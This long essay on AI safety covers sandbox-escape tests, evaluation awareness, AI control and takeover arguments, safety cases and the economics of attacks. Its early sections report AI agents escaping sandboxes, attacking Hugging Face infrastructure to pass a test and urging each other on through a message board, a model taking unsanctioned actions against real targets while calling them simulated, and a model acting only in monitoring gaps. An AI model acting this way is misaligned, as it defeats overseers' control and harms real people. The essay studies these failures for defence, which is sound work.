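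OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September, calls alignment "the primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer. Anthropic has some evidence that a model's motives and instructions matter as much as the restrictions of its sandbox. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Anthropic's models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut this by up to 96%.

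### When the model recognises the test

Newer models have done better on tests of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test built after the incident, in which agents faced very hard ExploitGym tasks and could find a second flag by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, less inclined to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests.

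These rates describe the model's behaviour in tests and may not predict how often it will misbehave at work. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The test with the second flag used only two planted targets, in one unusual kind of task. Astra failed in other situations. When it met a barrier such as an access-denied message, it looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

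Test results are also weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Suppose such a model completes 1,000 test scenarios without a failure. If the scenarios are independent and resemble real use, its failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, the only informative scenarios are the 40 in which it didn't suspect one. Those 40 show, with the same confidence, that its failure rate is below about 7%.

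An agent that works against its operators is the worst case. A model may consider that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would, as Anthropic asks its models to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a more informative figure from Anthropic. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, researchers' readings of the model's internal state linked its recognition of a test to a choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the measured rate.

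In the UK institute's hacking exercises in July, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used replicas of the exercise to test whether it would have behaved better had it known they were real. They found that the model's reasons for thinking the people were simulated were invalid, and that it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

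Even counting failures after the fact is hard. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents, a rate of about one in 47,000. The fourth was in a set of transcripts with internet access that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe, which makes the rate about one in 120 million. Neither rate measures the chance that Claude will attack a real system when it has a reason and an opportunity, because most of the transcripts probably offered neither. In the UK exercises, which offered both, the rate of unsanctioned action was about one in five. Those exercises involved a different model and covered a wider range of actions, but much of the gap comes from the different denominators.

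### A thousand copies of one decision

A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once. If each has a small chance of misbehaving, it matters a great deal whether they do so independently.

Suppose a company runs 500 agents, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of joining an attack. If they decide independently, the average number that join is 0.5, and the chance that ten or more join is less than one in a billion. If all 500 always decide alike, the average is the same, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all of them join. The company's defences might easily handle the first case but fail in the second. The company cannot find out which case it is in by measuring how often a single agent misbehaves.

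The agents at OpenAI were much closer to the second case. Most were copies of one model, working on similar tasks under similar instructions. They also influenced one another. Wijk and colleagues count 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in. Participation was about 20% until one agent showed that the break-in worked. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought an action was unauthorised, then resumed when another agent posted "GO". Testing one agent alone would have shown the pause but not the effect of the message.

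Defences that use one model to watch another are also weaker when the two models' errors are correlated, just as two filters are weaker when the same text can fool both. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and tends to judge in its favour, it may miss almost everything the agent does wrong. OpenAI's investigators encountered a mild form of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. This may have made its summaries too charitable.

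OpenAI now tests for this kind of influence. Astra's system card describes a test in which agents could reach a message board full of instructions to misbehave. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. This is good evidence that training can weaken the influence. But Astra still engaged with the board in 27% of runs, and the test did not include hundreds of live agents adapting their messages to persuade Astra.

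### If the first failure is the last

A company can usually recover from a successful prompt injection. It can close the channel the attack used, retrain the model, and estimate the risk better. It cannot recover this way from an irreversible failure, and a record without such failures is weak evidence of safety, because one would have ended the record. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats under separate claims, apparently for this reason. It also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

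Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes how one success by agents could become permanent. In this scenario, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and compromise the systems meant to find it. They recruit newer and more capable models, and the company hands over more of its work to them. Eventually the agents control how the company builds its next models. Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to take the first step within six months of the incident, and calls the incident "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. That figure is her impression, not a measurement. The agents in the incident made little effort to hide from people, and most were only trying to get a passing score. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* repeats Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these did, and a rogue AI that has escaped its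 servers and acts to evade human control.

The absolutist position on advanced AI rests on the possibility that an agent will work against its operators, not on the variety of possible inputs. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can fully control an AI more capable than people. One of his arguments is that an AI required to obey every order must break one if someone orders it to disobey. This paradox shows that perfect obedience is incoherent, but an operator doesn't need perfect obedience to keep an agent out of Hugging Face.

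Yampolskiy's stronger argument is that a superintelligent system would have to stay safe through every update and every attempt at misuse for as long as it exists, which he has compared to a perpetual-motion machine. If the chance of an irreversible failure stays at 0.1% a year, the probability of failure within 1,000 years is about 63%, and over a long enough period failure becomes almost certain. But this conclusion depends on the risk staying constant. If the chance is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total can never exceed 2%. A non-zero risk therefore doesn't guarantee disaster. The outcome depends on whether safety improves faster than the systems become dangerous, and Cotra's warning about sandboxes is a reason to fear that it will not.

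Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nothing like present methods will control a superintelligence. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well rather than writing its goals, so the goals that result may have little to do with the ones they wanted. Evolution similarly selected humans for having children, and humans invented contraception. A superintelligence with unintended goals would have reasons to take the resources that people need, and would be able to. Yudkowsky and Soares compare preventing this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, as developers can test weaker AI, but cannot reach it if it fails in flight. The two writers conclude that governments should stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

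The Hugging Face incident gives the first part of this argument some support. OpenAI wanted agents that were good at a security test, but the agents it trained put days of work into deceiving a check that did not exist. The incident provides much less evidence about the later steps. Training also left many of the agents with some scruples, and one vetoed another's plan to email a researcher for access because it amounted to manipulation. Astra's results suggest that developers can correct a bad tendency once they have seen it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that developers will be unable to do this when the first serious failure is fatal.

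### Is control research aimed at the wrong failure?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, shares much of this pessimism but makes a separate objection in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). Control researchers mostly study models of roughly human ability that scheme against their developers. Wentworth thinks these models pose a small part of the danger and the far stronger systems that follow pose most of it. His main worry is that a company will ask an early model how to align a superintelligence. The model, though not hostile, gives a plausible answer containing a mistake that its developers are not good enough to notice, and they build the superintelligence on that basis. Monitoring for sabotage would not catch the mistake, because the model did not make it deliberately.

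Both kinds of failure occurred in the Hugging Face case. The agents deliberately got round their restrictions, which is the behaviour control researchers prepare for. The investigators then had to rely on AI analysis that was often wrong, and they took some time to notice some of its errors. Sabin reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Experts could miss such unintentional errors more easily when judging a theory about a machine that does not yet exist than when studying a week of recorded events.

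Those who value partial control mostly accept that it will not hold a superintelligence. Greenblatt and Shlegeris want it for an earlier period, when models are capable enough to do useful research but people can still restrain them. A company could then use the models' work to improve alignment, and if it caught a model committing sabotage, it would have evidence to show governments and competitors. The answer to Wentworth is that control is necessary but not sufficient, because a company cannot begin to check for honest mistakes if the model may be planting deliberate ones. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle how much effort control deserves. If Wentworth is right that hostile early models account for only a small share of the danger, even perfect control of them would remove only that share.

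Whether control really buys time depends partly on what happens after a company catches a model. A stranger whose email fails can send another, but a company can withdraw a model after its first attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds unnoticed with probability *s*, the company catches all the others, and it stops the model with probability *r* each time it catches it. If the model keeps trying, the chance that it eventually succeeds is

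*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*)

If *s* is 10%, a company that always acts on what it catches faces a total risk of 10%, however many times the model tries. The risk rises to 18% if the company acts half the time, and to 53% if it acts one time in ten. The calculation assumes that stopping the model stops every copy, and that the next model does not have the same motives.

OpenAI responded on that scale after the July attack. It locked away the internal model, paused a form of training on its newest models, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now expects staff to pause a run after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In late May, by contrast, it had let training continue after catching an agent on the message board.

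## How does a safety case justify accepting some risk of failure?

A company that withdraws a model must eventually decide whether to bring it back, and testing cannot reduce the risk to zero. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation make such decisions using a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) explains that the system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. An absolutist would accept that presumption, but a safety case can succeed while admitting some chance of failure, if the company can show that the chance is small enough.

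### From design rules to arguments

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Most other industries then relied on design rules, such as a minimum wall thickness for pressure vessels. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules didn't make companies examine how their own systems could fail. A safety case requires them to do so. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil installation after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

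A safety case has three main parts. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the valve closes when the pressure is too high". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test record. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers start from one top claim and divide it into narrower ones until they have evidence for each.

The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. If that evidence is a model's failure on a set of hacking tests, it supports the claim only if the tests resemble the attacks that matter and the testers tried as hard as a criminal would. The safety case must include arguments for both.

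The developer also has to state when the safety case applies. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model. If the system improves by more than that, the case no longer applies and the developer must write a new one.

### How much risk is tolerable?

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has published figures for what counts as safe enough. It did so after Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The bands below come from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

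| Band | Yearly risk of death for one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Change or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Make the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonable measure is available |

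HSE calls these numbers "merely guidelines" and says the upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 13,000 British workers in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) died at work, which is far below the limit for workers. Public concern often matters more than the numbers. Domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks.

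In the tolerable band, the operator must keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the Court of Appeal's definition of "reasonably practicable" from a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. The mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when they only somewhat outweigh the risk.

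HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, explained to inspectors of major chemical sites how to apply this test. An operator had to answer "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million. It also mentioned a suggestion that, for the most serious tolerable risks, costs could reach ten times the benefit before they became grossly disproportionate.

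Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill ten people, and a new valve would reduce this to 1 in 100,000. Over 20 years the valve would save 0.018 lives on average, a benefit worth about £30,000. If the valve costs £200,000, that is nearly seven times the benefit. An operator close to the unacceptable band might still have to install it, while one close to the broadly acceptable band could probably decline.

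The scheme also contains absolute elements. No benefit normally justifies a risk in the top band, and HSE expects at least established good practice whatever the risk estimate. HSE also accepts that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk, however unlikely. Someone who counts the loss of human control over AI as one of these consequences could accept the scheme for factories and still reject it for superintelligence.

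HSE's bands concern deaths, so a company cannot use them to decide how many leaked contracts to tolerate. For AI catastrophes, Buhl and colleagues offer an illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. HSE's limit for one industrial site is 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills at least 50. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, as HSE's inspectors assumed, the site's limit for 1,000 deaths would be 1 in 100,000 a year. The AI limit is a hundred times stricter. That seems reasonable for a system that runs in many places at once, but a developer would also have to show that the system meets it.

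### What testing can show

By the same formula as for repeated attacks, an assistant that fails on each email with probability *p* gets through *n* independent emails without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. 300 emails without a failure support a failure rate below 1%, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 emails without a failure. A single failure among the 30,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300.

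A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 emails may still be too high, because an assistant that reads 500 emails a day would fail about once every 20 days.

In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained why testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that some industries want. The usual target for the most critical software on an airliner is less than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the 3/*n* rule, a test would have to run three times that long without a failure to establish this rate. They also showed that if someone starts with no opinion about a system, seeing it run for *t* hours without a failure gives them only about an even chance of another *t* hours without one. They considered other evidence, such as the developers' methods and their record with earlier products, and concluded that it could not establish such low rates either.

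Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit presents the same difficulty, because showing by testing alone that a system meets it would take 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. A company could instead run a million copies for 30 years, but only if the copies failed independently. That assumption may not hold, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another.

Littlewood and Strigini assumed that the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use. This is hard to arrange for an aircraft but possible, since conditions such as the weather don't depend on the test results. The assumption is harder to meet for a system under attack, because attackers change their methods according to what works.

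Suppose an assistant obeys every malicious email it receives, but only one email in 100,000 is malicious. A test on 30,000 ordinary emails has a 74% chance of containing no attack, so the assistant will probably pass. That result is correct for current mail, because the assistant's failure rate is far below 1 in 10,000. If a criminal then notices the weakness and sends 100 malicious emails a day, the same assistant will fail 100 times a day. The test result no longer applies because the test emails no longer represent the mail the assistant receives.

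Testers can add attacks, but the bound then holds only for attacks chosen in the same way, as results from Gray Swan's stronger version of Shade showed. The 3/*n* rule is still useful for failures that an attacker cannot influence, such as a mail server failing to apply its own settings.

### A small case for the email assistant

A safety case for an agent must therefore combine tests with other kinds of evidence. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a purchasing department wants the assistant to answer suppliers. The safety case covers one version of the model with a fixed list of tools for one year, and a person must approve every message that leaves the company.

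The top claim is that the chance of a stranger's email causing a confidential contract to leave the company within the year is below 5%. Three narrower claims support it:

1. Nothing leaves without approval. The evidence is the mail server's settings and a week in which engineers tried to get data out through every tool. They judge that there is a 1% chance of an attacker finding a route they missed.
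2. Attackers will get the model to propose a leak at most twice in the year. The department's logs suggest about 20 serious attempts a year, and testers who revised their attacks after each failure succeeded 10% of the time.
3. The people who approve messages will let through at most one proposed leak in 100. Colleagues hid 300 leaking drafts among the genuine ones, and the approvers caught them all.

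A contract can leak only through a route the engineers missed or with someone's approval. The chance of a leak through a missed route is 1%, and two proposed leaks, each with a 1% chance of approval, add at most 2%. The total is at most 3%, so the top claim seems to hold.

Engineers call an objection that would undermine a claim a "defeater". The most serious one here concerns the third claim. Colleagues thought up the leaks in the 300 drafts, but an attacker who has fooled the model can influence what it writes and make a leak look like the message the approver expects, such as a reply to a familiar supplier with the wrong contract attached. If approvers miss one in four such leaks, the chance that at least one of two gets through is 44%.

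The department could repeat the exercise with drafts written by skilled attackers. A more reliable answer is to make the mail server refuse to send any file from the contracts folder, even with approval. That limits what a careless approver can do. The assistant could still copy a contract's terms into the body of a message, so the case would need another claim to cover this. If nobody can answer the objection, the case has failed, and the assistant should not be able to both read the contracts and write to suppliers.

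HSE's test could require a department to reduce even a 3% annual risk of a leak. Suppose a leak would cost £200,000, making the expected loss £6,000 a year, and the new mail rule would cost £5,000 a year and prevent two-thirds of that loss, or £4,000. The rule would cost £1,000 a year more than it saves, but that is hardly grossly disproportionate, so a department that borrowed HSE's test would have to adopt the rule.

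### Four kinds of argument for AI

Joshua Clymer and colleagues applied the method to advanced AI in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). A developer could make four arguments: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it if it tried, that it is trustworthy even though it has the ability, or that other AI systems with enough credibility judge it to be safe. As models improve, the first argument stops working and developers have to rely on the other three. Buhl and colleagues described a process that companies and governments could use, in which the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides.

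*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), by a team from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere led by Tomek Korbak, works out the control argument for a hypothetical agent used inside an AI company. The company has to argue that the agent will not smuggle out sensitive data. A red team, which plays the attacker, modifies the model so that it tries to steal the data in a copy of the company's systems. The case then needs three claims: that the red team got the model to attack as well as it can, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the copy, and that the company extrapolates cautiously from the test results to real use.

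This design is less affected by models that detect a test, because the red team measures how much damage the model could do if it tried. The model could still deliberately perform poorly, so the first claim is necessary.

Feakins and colleagues think most of this work starts too late. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not just because it did not crash in tests. AI developers tend to write their safety cases when a model is finished, and argue mainly that they could find nothing wrong with it. In a full safety case, choices about training data or whether a model's reasoning stays readable would also count as evidence. This criticism seems right for agents too. The mail rule in the small case does more for safety than any further test of the model, and is easiest to include before anyone depends on the assistant.

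### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to published safety cases from a leading AI company. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a model acting on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's review (2025) summarises the three general claims behind this conclusion: Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals.

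The first of these claims soon became weaker. In April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos Preview as more capable and autonomous than any of its earlier models, and better at getting around restrictions. The company also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring and security. It rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

In August 2026 Anthropic raised the rating to "low". The new case has eight main claims, the first being that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving signs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic admits many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. The case used to rest on limits to what models can do, and it now rests on Anthropic's ability to notice what they do. That is a weaker position, because a company that overestimates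 its ability to catch a model may get no warning of the mistake.

Anthropic says it raised the rating because the recent incidents in hacking tests left it more uncertain. According to Mowshowitz, it still thinks its arguments probably support "very low". The company lost some confidence in its argument without finding which step was wrong. Raising the rating was the right response because the incidents had gone unnoticed for months, and much of the case depends on Anthropic noticing such incidents.

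In its safety case, Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause reversible harm would need several attempts, some of them in places the company monitors, and that the company would catch at least one and respond. One of its monitors reads a quarter of the potentially harmful actions in the most common coding tools. If that monitor recognised half of the bad actions it read, it would have a 12.5% chance of catching any one attempt and a 93% chance of catching at least one of 20. But this assumes that the model does not choose where to act. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. A model that acted only in those gaps could make all 20 attempts unseen.

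Mowshowitz also complains that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium". He would lean towards "medium" himself. The words are easy to confuse. In June Anthropic had to correct its report on Mythos 5 because the summary rated the risk "low" and the detailed section rated it "very low". Numerical estimates would make disagreements easier to see, but Littlewood and Strigini's argument suggests that no test could support such estimates. For now, a reader can learn more from the eight claims and the objections to them than from the rating.

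A premise of a safety case can also turn out to be false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months. Any argument that depended on the filters covering all of the company's traffic would have been wrong during that time, even if its logic was sound. The article also reports that in August Anthropic downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February.

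### Writing the case to fit the answer

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and explain away evidence that it isn't. She thinks safety engineers are most useful when they try to show that a system is unsafe.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had been finished only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the work on it had been careless because nearly everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards it listed marked "open". An independent adviser endorsed the case without checking it properly.

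Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only rubber-stamp a decision. They see the same worry in Ryan Greenblatt's objection that safety cases have bad effects on how companies think. He would rather see companies collect evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This answers his complaint about the method, but in 2025 he also argued that if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies are unlikely to produce strong safety cases in time, because the science is immature and competition makes it hard to delay. Anthropic's reports show that a company can write a safety case under those conditions, but they don't show that the case can be strong.

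One remedy for bias is to make authors look for defeaters, or objections to their claims, and publish what they find. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through an example safety case for an imaginary company. The team collected objections from an earlier case, a group brainstorm and the writing process. They listed each one beside the claim it threatened and left some unresolved. Many would have defeated an argument that the model was incapable of harm, but they weakened this case less because it relied mainly on control measures. Such a list helps a reviewer, but the objections still come from the people who wrote the case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) cites work in which researchers tried using language models to find more.

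Another remedy, suggested by Clymer and colleagues, is for reviewers to consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence examined risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that an opposing argument would be useless for AI, where the company usually knows far more about its model than any reviewer does.

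### Letting the reviewers in

Independent review has already improved Anthropic's cases. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in its February report, that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since. A reader who checked only the final rating would have missed the weakness in the argument.

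But reviewers can assess only what they are allowed to see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped its publication, but it did neither, and they did not change their conclusions. A company's power to redact or block reviews weakens a review system even when the company doesn't use it, because the public might never hear about a blocked review.

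Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

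This kind of access addresses what went wrong with the Nimrod more directly than another review of a finished document would, because the evaluators can look for evidence that the document leaves out. Even preparing for outside evaluators can help. Anthropic discovered the transcripts that contained its fourth break-in while gathering material to share with METR. However, the arrangements are new, and both companies agreed to them voluntarily, so an AI company may be able to end its evaluators' access, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

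Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has also had the power since April 2026 to request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz points out that the trust did not request a review of the August report.

### When the answer is no

A safety case is useful only if it can fail. The developer has to show that a system is safe enough, so a lack of evidence should stop a release. OpenAI did roughly this in August 2026, when it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). It released Astra the following month.

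The same article describes a less clear example. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, a model more capable than Mythos 5, but told Axios it was one of many exploratory models it never meant to release. Its staff were already using Model 2 heavily for coding and other work. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from misuse by customers, but does little to stop the model from sabotaging the company's own research. Anthropic therefore had to make a case for internal use too, and Mowshowitz reports that it first tried Model 2 in a few places with better controls. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

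A refusal also depends on the company keeping to the limit it set beforehand. Anthropic's August report lists changes to its safety policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The company may have had good reasons, since the old wording was simpler and less specific. But Mowshowitz expects any leading lab to change a threshold that its model has crossed if the lab believes the model is harmless. He would rather labs kept to the old threshold, even if that had drawbacks, because a company under pressure to release a model will easily believe that the limit was wrong.

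## What does the economics of attack and defence add?

The safety case for the email assistant assumed about 20 serious attacks a year. The real number depends on what attackers can gain and what each attempt costs them. The traditional model of computer security ignores both. It assumes one defender facing one attacker who will try everything, so the defender has to block every possible attack. Herley (2016) objects in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that not every user can face such an attacker. If the internet had two billion users and two million criminals, there would be a thousand users for each criminal to attack. Most users ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm.

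### The attacker's profit

An attacker who wants money has a reason to go ahead only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and earns *G* when it succeeds, the condition is

*pG* > *c*

The cost of an attack includes finding victims and turning access into money. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, give the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. The guess may occasionally work, but learning the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

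Suppose an attacker emails one injected text to 100,000 assistants and fools 0.05% of them, the rate OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol against OpenAI's own automated attacker. That is 50 assistants on average. If the campaign costs $2,000, the attacker must make more than $40 per success to profit. The attacker won't make that much from a mailbox full of newsletters, but might from one that leads to a payment.

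Now suppose the attacker wants files worth $1 million from one company's assistant, and writes a new email for each attempt at a cost of $5. If each email has the same 0.05% chance of success, the attacker needs 2,000 attempts on average, which cost $10,000. The company could lock out each sender after ten emails, but ten emails still have a 0.5% chance of success. That chance is worth about $5,000 to the attacker and costs $50, so opening another account is still worth the money. A success rate that makes most mailboxes unprofitable to attack therefore gives this company little protection.

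Attackers who put effort into each victim also have to know whom to choose. According to Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, such attacks are profitable only if value is visible and concentrated in a few victims. If one mailbox in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the attacker needs a sign that is about 500 times as common among the valuable mailboxes as among the rest. A company whose website lists its finance director and large contracts gives attackers such a sign.

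### Cheaper attempts

If attacks cost nothing, the profit condition would not rule any out, and the traditional model would apply again. Herley thought this unlikely, calling cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". He classed emails tailored to their recipients as attacks that do not scale, because someone has to research each recipient.

Language models can now do that research. If a person spends half an hour preparing a tailored email, at a cost of $10, and 0.05% of such emails succeed, the attack is worthwhile only against targets worth more than $20,000. If a model does the same work for ten cents, the threshold falls to $200. A model can also raise the success rate, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker did by tailoring its text to its target.

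Cheaper emails do not remove an attacker's other costs. Herley argues that turning access into money is usually the hardest part. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit people to receive the money and send it on in a form that banks cannot reverse. Each recruit is useful only once or twice. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million.

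An agent that can make payments may let thieves reach the money in fewer steps, but its owner can reduce *G* by capping or delaying payments. Owners and email providers can also raise *c*. A charge of one cent per message would add $1,000 to the cost of the campaign against 100,000 assistants, so the attacker would need $60 from each success instead of $40. Herley also suggests decoy accounts that waste attackers' effort.

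These measures work less well against attackers who are not seeking money. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get passing scores, and OpenAI was paying for their computing time.

### What the defender should spend

Amer and colleagues give a simple lower limit on the defender's losses. Suppose that a given use of the system comes from an attacker with probability α, that the attack then succeeds with probability σ, and that a success costs at least λ. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least

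α × σ × λ

If one email in 10,000 is malicious (α), 5% of malicious emails succeed (σ) and each success costs $50,000, the expected loss is 25 cents per email. For an assistant that reads 100,000 emails a year, that is $25,000. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail makes no difference to this figure. The three quantities can affect one another. A better filter lowers σ, and may also lower α if attackers move on to easier targets. News of a successful theft may raise α.

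In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland asked how much a company should spend to reduce such a loss. Let *v* be the current probability of a breach, *L* the loss it would cause, and *S*(*z*, *v*) the probability that remains after the company spends *z*. The company chooses *z* to maximise

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) explain in *Investing in Cybersecurity* that the model assumes each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. The company should therefore stop spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad classes of *S*, the company should never spend more than *vL*/*e*, about 37% of the expected loss.

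Suppose that spending *z* dollars on better filters reduces the company's $25,000 loss to 25,000/(1 + *z*/6,250). The first $6,250 halves the loss, but the next $6,250 would save only about $4,200. In this case the company should spend exactly $6,250, or 25% of the original loss. Its total yearly cost is then $18,750, including $12,500 in losses it has chosen to accept.

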